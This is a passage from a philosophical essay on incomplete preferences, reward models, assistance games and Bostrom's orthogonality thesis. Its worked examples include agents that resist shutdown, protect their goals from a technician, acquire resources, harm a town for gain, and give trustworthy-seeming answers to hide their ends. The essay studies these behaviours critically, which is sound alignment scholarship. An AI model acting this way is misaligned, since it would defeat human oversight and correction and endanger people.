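Designers sometimes use a limit instead of a weight. Suppose a delivery company wants its vans to make as many deliveries as possible while using at most 10 units of power on average. Plan A makes 8 deliveries for 10 units, and plan B makes 10 deliveries for 12, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether a van follows its plan or makes a short run of 4 deliveries for 2 units. With the toss, A averages 6 deliveries for 6 units and B averages 7 for 7. Both keep to the limit, so B is now better. Bowling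 and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with such limits can violate independence, in which case no reward of the kind they study represents them.

An absolute priority violates continuity. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider an assistant that should always shut down when told to. Suppose it gets a bonus of 100 for obeying and each of its tasks is worth 30. It will obey if resisting would let it finish three more tasks, but not if it could finish four. An infinite bonus would make it obey, but it could no longer tell a good task from a poor one, since infinity plus 30 is no more than infinity plus 20. Benavoli and his colleagues propose scoring the assistant with a pair of numbers, one for obedience and one for the tasks, and comparing the task numbers only when the obedience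 numbers tie. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give a condition under which representing preferences requires such a pair. They also show that the best policies for such pairs keep many convenient properties that the best policies under a constraint lose.

A pair of numbers used in this way still ranks any two options, so it doesn't allow for gaps in the ranking. This approach also suits only a few commands. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an assistant that gave absolute priority to not killing could never drive.

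### What forced choices record

No one can write down the right weights for a good conversation, so developers of language models learn a reward from people's choices. A person sees two answers and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

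In a common version, the chance that someone picks x over y is 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))), where r is the score. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 90% if x leads by about 2.2.

Suppose developers use this method to train a program that gives career advice. The people they ask split evenly between law and music, and also between music and law with a raise, but 90% pick law with the raise over law without it. No scores fit all these results. An even split between law and music implies equal scores, but then 90% should also pick law with the raise over music. If the same number of people make each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for law with the raise, 0 for music and −0.58 for law without it. The reward model then predicts that 64% will pick law with the raise over music, and 64% will pick music over law without it. A program that maximizes this score will recommend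 law whenever the raise is available and music whenever it isn't, although people split evenly between the careers in both cases.

The choices contained evidence of a gap, which the model lost by giving each option one score. A single choice contains no such evidence. Wang points out that a traveler who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have deliberated until she came to prefer Lisbon.

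Developers could let people answer "neither", but someone might give that answer because she is unsure or doesn't care. Wang thinks most people would need conceptual training to tell these cases apart, and that relying on trained experts would make the data less representative. This is too pessimistic about ruling out indifference, because people can reveal a gap in their preferences without having the concept of one. The small improvement test asks only for a few comparisons, and Messerli and Reuter ran it on people they recruited online. Uncertainty is harder to rule out, since an unsure person may also not prefer an option after a small improvement.

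Forced choices can also affect whether a machine should ask before it acts. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistance game in which a robot's only aim is to maximize a person's utility, which it has to learn from her choices. The robot proposes replacing the status quo, o, with x. It can carry out x, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either allows x or switches the robot off and keeps o. Their example is a retailer's customer service assistant that makes proposals about refunds.

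Suppose a robot is certain that option x is worth 6 to a person and option o is worth 4, and knows that she picks the wrong one a tenth of the time. Deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, so the robot does better to carry out x without asking. Suppose instead that x is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. Acting at once is then worth 4 and deferring is worth 5.6, so the robot should ask. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never best when the robot is certain of a fallible person's utility, and always best when the robot is uncertain and the person makes no mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with fallible people, robots that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

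They then suppose that the person has two utility functions, which may disagree about x and o. She chooses by weighting the two functions, and the weight varies a little between occasions, so she sometimes reverses her choice when the functions disagree. A robot that fits a single function to her choices treats these reversals as mistakes. It might be certain that x is worth 6.2 and o is worth 6, and expect her to pick o 40% of the time. By its estimate, deferring to her is then worth 6.12, less than the 6.2 for x, so it carries out x without asking, even though neither option is better for her.

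They propose letting her report that x and o are incomparable and giving the robot a separate payoff for each utility function. If she makes no mistakes, deferring is then never dominated, meaning no other action is better. They say this essentially restores their earlier results, but the new result is weaker. When one function favors x and the other favors o, carrying out x may not be dominated either, so the robot could act without asking and still satisfy the model. The robot needs a further rule, such as deferring whenever it can't rank its actions.

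### Whether machines can face hard choices

People can tell a hard choice from a tie, and they can often deliberate until they prefer one option. In a paper at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang argues that current AI agents can do neither. He calls these failures the Identification Problem and the Resolution Problem.

He doesn't think differing from people is a defect in itself, since we have long let ordinary software make decisions without asking it to recognize hard ones. But he thinks the Identification Problem obstructs attempts to align AI systems with human values. If experts in ethics were certain that efficiency and fairness have no exact exchange rate, no choice of weights would make an agent agree with them. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. If Sartre's student had easily chosen between his mother and the Free French,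 we would think something was wrong with him. This comparison is less persuasive, because the student's ease would suggest he didn't care about one of them, while a machine's ease may only mean that someone set its weights in advance.

Wang argues that an even split in an agent's probabilities between two options isn't enough to identify a hard choice, one in which the agent can't rank the options, because ignorance and equality also produce even splits.

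Wang's own suggestion is an ensemble, an agent with several reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. The agent applies the unanimity rule to these models and counts a choice as hard when they disagree. Wang distinguishes this from robust optimization, in which engineers also consider a range of weights but assume that one set is correct.

Wang hasn't tested the idea, and he expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model. It's also unclear where the range of weights would come from. If developers train several reward models on the same forced choices, the models may differ only by chance, and their disagreement will then reflect ignorance rather than a gap in people's preferences. Setting the range requires finding out which trades people accept, which they refuse and which they can't settle. The proposal also weakens his diagnosis that AI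 agents miss hard choices because they are optimizers. Each reward model in his ensemble ranks options as an optimizer does, so the trouble with most agents is that they have only one reward model.

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) drew a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory of parity. Machine learning always needs an objective function, which turns a system's results into one number, and he argues that no such function can represent a person's choices when her options are on a par. He therefore rejects the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hope that machines could align themselves with people by learning their reward functions. He also argues that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one, which a machine can then apply.

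But the number used in training need not measure how good the options are. Developers could show a model thousands of pairs of options, each labeled "better", "worse", "equal" or "hard", and reward it for predicting the label. The objective function would then measure accuracy, and the model could still answer "hard". Wang accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could collect good enough labels. He adds that predicting people's answers is not deliberating. If he is right, Goodman's argument counts against using one number to represent everything people value, but not against machine learning as such.

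Chang has also proposed a remedy, which she calls the Parity Framework. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) recommends building separate small algorithms for different kinds of choice, each covering situations in which the same things matter. When a choice is genuinely hard, the machine should leave it to a person, whose commitment then helps shape the values the machine should follow.

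Wang criticizes Goodman and an earlier essay by Chang for not specifying which AI systems they mean, or why machines must recognize hard choices when older software didn't have to. He also thinks it unhelpful to define a machine's hard choices in terms of reasons, because a car's software can brake for pedestrians every time without responding to any reason. His complaint that they make no constructive proposal hardly applies to the draft. But his practical objection, that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat its own purpose, does apply. The liver study suggests a compromise in which people can take months to choose a rule, and a computer then applies it as soon as an organ becomes available.

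The Resolution Problem arises once an agent has recognized a hard choice. It could ask a person or pick at random, but Wang doubts that it could revise its own objectives until it preferred one option. Some programs already modify their rewards, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote to serve human purposes. He is also unsure whether anyone should want agents to go further. An agent that can revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and people may want to keep some trade-offs for themselves. But he suggests that if we ever hold AI agents accountable for their hard choices, they will have to resolve them, because an agent that picks at random is only partly responsible for the result.

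Resolution seems less important when an agent chooses for someone else. The student's deliberation mattered because he was deciding what kind of son and citizen to be. If a travel program deliberated and came to prefer Lisbon, that would settle nothing about the traveler. The program would help her more by telling her that the choice is hers.

### Scores and ways of valuing

None of these proposals is meant to distinguish Anderson's modes of valuation. Suppose a hospital's robot earns 1 point for each minute it saves and loses 50 for deceiving a patient. It will lie whenever a lie saves more than 50 minutes. A nurse who respects her patients doesn't treat her own convenience as even a small reason to deceive them. If the hospital gives honesty absolute priority, the robot will behave as she does in this respect and never lie to save time. But she also knocks before she enters and notices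 when a patient is embarrassed. The hospital would have to reward each of these things separately, or train the robot on people's judgments of how nurses behave. Either way, the robot's standard of respect comes from people who already understand respect.

In a draft, Chang blames many failures of AI systems on their use of something measurable in place of a value. Amazon wanted to hire the best candidates, but it trained a program to find people like those it had already hired, who were mostly men. The program marked down résumés that mentioned women's clubs. Another program was supposed to identify patients who needed extra care, but it predicted their medical costs instead. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified, because Black people tend to receive the same care as white people only when they are much sicker. Chang concludes that machines should process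 information about values themselves. This seems unlikely to avoid substitutes altogether, since the label "fair" in a data set is only a record of someone's judgment. A better measure might also have corrected both programs, whereas Anderson's objection applies even to a score that measures the right thing.

People's preferences are often used as a substitute for values. Chang imagines a narcissist called Adam who always puts himself first. Even if we corrected his factual beliefs and made his mental states coherent, he might still be a narcissist, and a machine that satisfied his preferences would then not be following human values. In the terms used for the maximizing model, Adam can be formally rational without being substantively rational.

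Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the same substitution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the view they oppose as assuming that preferences adequately represent values, that being rational means maximizing preference satisfaction, and that aligning AI systems with preference data makes them safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with norms for its role. A tutoring program, for example, could follow the norms for tutors, which don't treat a pupil's wish for a finished essay as a reason to write it for him.

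Wang objects that preference data are plentiful, and that the alternatives depend more on experts and are therefore less democratic. He also points out that the norms for a role can produce hard choices of their own. Norms for roles do leave such gaps, but they may still be a better guide than preferences to what a system should respect and what it may merely use, because they can specify which reasons count.

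Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. They chose these from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite four influential works, all closely tied to learning from human preferences or feedback, so the sample probably exaggerates how far the whole field depends on preferences.

### Whether language models maximize anything

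The car's planning software literally maximizes a score, because it calculates a number for each path and takes the best. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, and developers then use rewards to make some continuations more likely. The model does not have to calculate a reward when it answers a question. Wang therefore thinks a model choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona is only playing the part of someone who chooses, because good seafood and low prices are not its objectives. Some models learn to follow a written list of principles, but he thinks developers still settle the trade-offs among these principles during training, with a single score.

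So we can't infer that a model will rank every pair of options just because it was trained on a single score. Wang notes that advanced models may well call a choice hard and explain which option is better in which respect. The distinction between choosing and playing a part is harder to maintain when a model can act, because the action has the same effect either way. For example, Benavoli and colleagues mention language-model assistants in customer service that can decide whether to refund a customer.

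Some researchers have tested whether language models choose as expected utility theory requires and whether they are averse to risk and losses. According to Wang, all the studies of this kind that he reviews assume that the model either prefers one of two options or is indifferent, so an answer of "neither" can only mean that it is indifferent. Fitting a utility function to such answers doesn't show that the model has complete preferences, because the method assumes completeness. A bad fit could still be evidence against completeness, as in the career program example.

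Maarten Buyl and colleagues say that a model needs discretion when its principles conflict. But Wang points out that principles can also conflict over options that someone finds equally good, as when a shopper is indifferent between two bundles of fruit.

He also holds that behavior alone can't clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. Small improvements to one option can help rule out equality, and experimenters can test them more thoroughly on language models than on people. A model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers, so an experimenter could raise the lawyer's salary a little at a time and record how often the model still picks music. If the answers stayed roughly the same until the raise was large, that would suggest a gap in the model's ranking.

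## Whether plural values limit which ends an agent can pursue

The maximizing model accepts any consistent set of ends, so an agent that wants only a larger heap of pebbles can meet its standard of rationality. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defended a bolder claim about which agents could exist. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. Anderson thinks that some ends make no sense, so her theory might seem to rule out some of these agents.

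### Intelligence as skill with means

Bostrom's examples are artificial minds that care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks it would be easier to build one of these than a system with humanlike values. He allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a powerful system whatever goal they chose.

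Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be very good at planning and could, for instance, schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

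Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis in the same way against the idea that moral knowledge would improve an intelligent agent's goals. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could excel at planning while lacking whatever faculty it needs to understand them. This defense works because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, so a critic can either show that the thesis fails on his definition or argue that the definition leaves out something important.

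### Paperclips and stamps

Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and stamps for their own sake and has no exchange rate between them. It finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as many expected paperclips and at least as many expected stamps. This is the unanimity rule with two utility functions, one counting paperclips and the other stamps. If there is a limit on how many of each the agent could make, its preferences satisfy all the conditions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem. They are also incomplete, because the agent has no preference between 1,000 paperclips and 1,000 stamps, and adding one more stamp would not change that.

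The agent's ends are as arbitrary as any of Bostrom's examples. The theorem allows any set of continuous utility functions, so we could replace the stamps with grains of sand or anything else that can be counted. Dropping completeness therefore excludes no ends, and it allows combinations of ends that an agent with a single utility function could not have.

Suppose the agent now has 100 days and a factory that runs for ten hours a day, making either 100 paperclips or 100 stamps an hour. The agent can start production at once, or spend the first ten days building a second, identical factory and then run both for the remaining 90.

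| What it makes | With one factory | With two factories |
|---|---|---|
| Only paperclips | 100,000 paperclips | 180,000 paperclips |
| Equal numbers | 50,000 of each | 90,000 of each |
| Only stamps | 100,000 stamps | 180,000 stamps |

The agent has no preference among the three plans that use one factory, or among the three that use two. But whatever mix it could make with one factory, it could make more of the same mix with two. Each plan with one factory therefore has a better alternative, so none is maximal, and if the agent follows Sen's rule it will build the second factory. This is true even though the agent does not prefer every plan with two factories to every plan with one, since 180,000 stamps are no better for it than 100,000 paperclips.

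Similar reasoning applies to survival. If someone switches the agent off after 50 days, its two factories will have run for only 40 of the planned 90 days and made 80,000 items instead of 180,000. Bostrom calls goals like acquiring resources and staying in operation *convergent*, because they help with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the corresponding claim about power as a claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend by default to pursue power if they were instrumentally rational. The gap between paperclips and stamps doesn't weaken this tendency, because the same means serve both ends. Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown relies instead on gaps between being shut down at different times.

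The gap does change how the agent treats trade-offs between its two ends. An agent that valued one stamp as much as two paperclips would make only stamps and would object if anyone asked it for paperclips. The agent with the gap has no reason to look for the right mix. If someone offers it 12,000 stamps for 10,000 paperclips, it may accept or refuse, and the same is true if the offer rises to 13,000 stamps.

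The gap also affects whether the agent protects its own goals. Bostrom argues that agents usually have reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve their current goals if they keep them. Suppose a technician is about to remove the agent's interest in stamps, after which it would make 180,000 paperclips. The agent could have chosen that plan anyway, so it has no preference for stopping her. It would have reason to stop her if she wanted to make it care only about buttons, because it would then make neither paperclips nor stamps. People could therefore shift this agent from one of its ends to another fairly easily, but would find it harder to make it give up both.

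Giving the agent a good end as well would not be enough to make it safe. Suppose its designers add a third utility function, which counts the people alive in a nearby town. The agent could make 10,000 more stamps by draining the town's water supply, which would kill a hundred people. Because it has no exchange rate between stamps and lives, it does not rank this plan below sparing them, so Sen's rule permits both. The rule would forbid the agent to kill people only when it gained nothing by doing so. To protect the town, the designers would have to rule out utility functions that give lives too little weight, and that requires a judgement about how much people matter, which the formal theory does not supply.

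### Ends that make no sense

On Anderson's rational attitude theory, paperclips merit use and people merit respect, so an agent that cared about paperclips for their own sake and treated people as raw materials would be wrong about both. Piper quotes Anderson as saying that people who defend an ideal must be able to tell a story that gives it some point and reveals what is missing from the perspectives that reject it. A woman who collects old paperclips might explain how ingenious the design is, or how her grandfather taught her to tell the makers apart. It is hard to think of a story that would give some point to making a ten-billionth identical paperclip.

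Anderson's theory excludes some ends but still leaves people many to choose from. If two very different ways of pursuing a person's ends each make adequate sense of what she values, Anderson says, "reason permits the pursuit of either one." She also thinks that people may rightly care about different worthy things. Anderson and Pildes call it irrational to befriend an evil person, but they don't think that rationality requires befriending any particular person. Raz excludes even less in one respect, since he thinks that someone who cares more about money than about friends makes no mistake.

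How many ends Anderson can exclude depends on her test of endorsement from a common point of view. She would like the test to exclude racism, but the 1995 review in *Hypatia* argues that her social account of rationality cannot exclude it as neatly as she sometimes implies.

Anderson's norms for the discussion may not rule out racism. They give every competent person an equal voice, which should allow the people whom racists despise to object. But the participants need some standard of competence, and racists have often denied that the people they despise are competent. The norms also require participants to work from reasons they all accept. If almost everyone in a society accepts a racist assumption, including some of its victims, it could count as one of those reasons.

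Anderson can reply that her norms also require participants to apply reasons consistently to their own and other people's proposals, and to have ways of criticizing what they currently accept as reasons. Few racist standards of competence would survive if people applied them to the racists too. This is a good reply, but it makes racism's failure depend on how the discussion would go, and someone has to work through the arguments to find that out. The *Hypatia* review counts this as an advantage because it lets Anderson's theory account for the complexity of racism. A theory that treated racism as a simple error of reasoning would have trouble explaining how so many educated people defended it to one another for so long.

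Even if Anderson's test excludes both racism and the love of paperclips, an agent could still pursue either end effectively. An agent fails the test when other people could not reasonably endorse his attitudes, but he can have such attitudes and still get what he wants. Even if it is irrational to befriend a gangster, someone who does so may be an excellent accountant. A legislature that wanted to keep black people from voting could draft its law skillfully.

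Anderson and Pildes connect attitudes with competence at one point, when they cite Damasio's view that people need emotions to focus their deliberation. If this were true of every possible agent, a paperclip maximizer would need something that worked like emotion. But its emotions would not have to be fitting, since greed and contempt also direct attention, and alarm at a shortage of wire would help it make paperclips.

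Anderson makes valuing depend on shared social norms, so a solitary machine that made paperclips might not value them in her sense, but it would still make them. Bostrom allows that a system could lack anything like human beliefs and desires, and he thinks his orthogonality thesis would still hold for such systems if someone could build them to pursue any given goal. Anderson can therefore deny that the machine has ends in the full sense, but this gives us no reason to fear it less.

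### Two senses of intelligence

The other way to resist Bostrom is to reject his definition of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal. If Müller and Cannon are right, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

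They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, and someone raised to count grains of sand could come to think he had better things to do. A machine that surpassed people in general intelligence should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to step outside the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon say that it would then be considering a wider *frame*, or set of things that might be relevant. People also widen the frame when they play. An adult may let a child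 win because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, or may stop playing to attend to something more important. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of killing its opponents to win could not also realize that some things matter more than winning.

This is a version of the claim that high intelligence requires an ability to handle plural values, since the adult has to see that victory, the child's pleasure and other duties all bear on what to do. Their contrast between a foot soldier and a general supports the claim less well. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general must keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general gives up one means for the sake of an end she never questions, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their subgoals all the time.

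The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because it is hard to think of any that does not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, but says it needs a criterion to compare them. If a paperclip maximizer considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and will usually keep the goal it has. Häggström says that if it switched because ecosystems seemed worthier, its original goal was to make paperclips only until something worthier came along.

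Häggström describes one situation in which a paperclip maximizer would change its final goal. A more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer complies, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer accepts because this leads to more paperclips.

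Häggström also argues that a Go machine could consider the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it without changing its goal. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the thought is false when the number of wins is the same either way, so an intelligent machine would not believe it. If "better" refers to a standard outside the machine's goal, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the machine may accept the thought as true without acting on it. Moral truth could change the machine's goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes the agent act accordingly. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out, and he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

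Häggström admits that his reply about ecosystems is slightly circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals like maximizing paperclips. It also assumes that an agent's present goal determines whether the agent should change it. The goals of the agent that wanted paperclips and stamps did not determine whether it should let the technician remove its interest in stamps. Häggström thinks that people change their goals more readily than such machines would because people lack a clear view of what they ultimately want. Chang would describe some of these changes differently. If two careers are on a par, someone who commits to one need not have been confused beforehand. A very intelligent machine with ends like hers might leave some goals open for the same reason.

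Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with picturing an agent's goals as moving through the space of possible goals until they settle somewhere. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, while all agents' goals would settle in the same place if intelligence leads agents to a single true morality. Häggström notes that there might also be a moderate number of resting places. Anderson's theory suggests what those might be, since she thinks that many ways of life make sense and many others do not. But her theory gives no reason to expect intelligent agents to end up in one of them. We would still have to show that they could recognize which ends make sense and that recognizing this would motivate them.

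*Architectural Wisdom* and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* continue the dispute. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis. It defines intelligence as the ability to optimize a given goal, and attributes the ability that interests Müller and Cannon, questioning whether a goal is worth optimizing, to wisdom. The paper argues that intelligence can't imply wisdom, because the orthogonality thesis would then be false. This won't persuade Müller and Cannon, who accept the thesis only for instrumental intelligence. The paper proposes giving AI systems a separate layer for wisdom. That may be sensible, but the layer's designers would need a standard for deciding which goals are worth pursuing, and they would face the same difficulties as Anderson.

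*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept this, since he says that an intelligent alien shaped by evolution would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and that a social one might resent free-riders. But he claims that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. The evolutionary argument would apply to machines if the way they acquire intelligence also gave them particular values. Language models do learn from texts full of human values, but a system can learn what people value without sharing those values.

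Part of the disagreement is about whether the orthogonality thesis shows what is possible or what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Bostrom refutes the idea that AI is bound to behave morally, but objects that people treat this theoretical possibility as if it made hostile AI likely. The evolutionary argument is more promising as an argument about likelihood, since the machines people build might tend to have more varied ends even if a paperclip maximizer is possible.

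However, the argument for risk does not need the strongest form of the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a more cautious version, on which making a system very good at means-end reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post inviting criticism of Müller and Cannon's paper, one of the two also states the argument's conclusion as a claim about what goals a superintelligence might have. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think that a generally intelligent machine could question its goals. To remove the risk, they would have to show that it would question them and then choose better ones.

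### Apples and oranges

Allan McCay argues more directly that plural values limit machine intelligence. His article *Apples and oranges*, published in *AI & Society* in 2025, is about choices between values so different that no single metric can meaningfully compare them. He concludes that AI may be slower to take over work such as law, in which people have to balance justice against efficiency or rights against risk. In his view, a system that excelled at other cognitive tasks but could not rationally resolve such conflicts would have "superishintelligence", not superintelligence. He also argues that AI would be harder to align with human values if it could not compare some outcomes on a shared scale. An article in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, adds the example of an architect who must balance a building's beauty, longevity and cost.

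McCay's second conclusion is the one that bears on Bostrom, and its plausibility depends on what kind of conflict the machine can't resolve. Some acts of justice clearly matter more than some acts of mercy, even if the two values have no common unit. A machine that missed this would lack an ability that any competent judge has. But if two options are incomparable, there is no correct ranking to miss, and Sen's rule permits the machine to take either. Chang thinks a person can choose between options that are on a par by committing herself to one, but this is an exercise of the will, and it's unclear why failing to do it would make a machine less intelligent.

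Even a real weakness of this kind need not stop a machine from pursuing bad ends. A paperclip maximizer in a court case would have to predict how the judge would weigh justice against efficiency, but it would not have to weigh them itself. A skilled lawyer who cares about neither may predict this very well.

McCay's follow-up post, *An incommensurability benchmark* (2026), suggests a stronger version of the argument. It quotes the AI company Anthropic, which wrote that people still had an advantage over its models in research judgement, including choosing "which problems matter". McCay infers that a model may have to deal with incommensurable values to make this choice. If so, an agent that couldn't handle plural values would be worse at research, and therefore at pursuing any end that depended on it.

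A model that chooses problems on behalf of scientists must weigh plural values, because scientists care about medicine, pure mathematics and much else. It is less clear that an agent with one end of its own must do so. Suppose a paperclip maximizer must choose between research on cheaper steel and research on faster machines. The projects differ in cost, risk and scope, but these differences matter to it only insofar as they affect how many paperclips it can expect. It may find the choice very difficult because it doesn't know how the research will turn out, but more information would help. An agent with a single end faces fewer conflicts of value than people do, which may make it a more efficient planner.

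McCay concedes that models might get better at such choices, and he proposes a benchmark, or a kind of Turing test, to measure whether they do. Examiners could agree on the answer in easy cases, such as weighing a grave injustice against a small saving. In hard cases, they might only be able to check whether the model recognized the difficulty and gave relevant reasons. The test would be useful to anyone deciding whether to let a model advise judges or architects. It would not reveal the model's ends, because a paperclip maximizer that wanted people to trust it would also have reason to give good answers.
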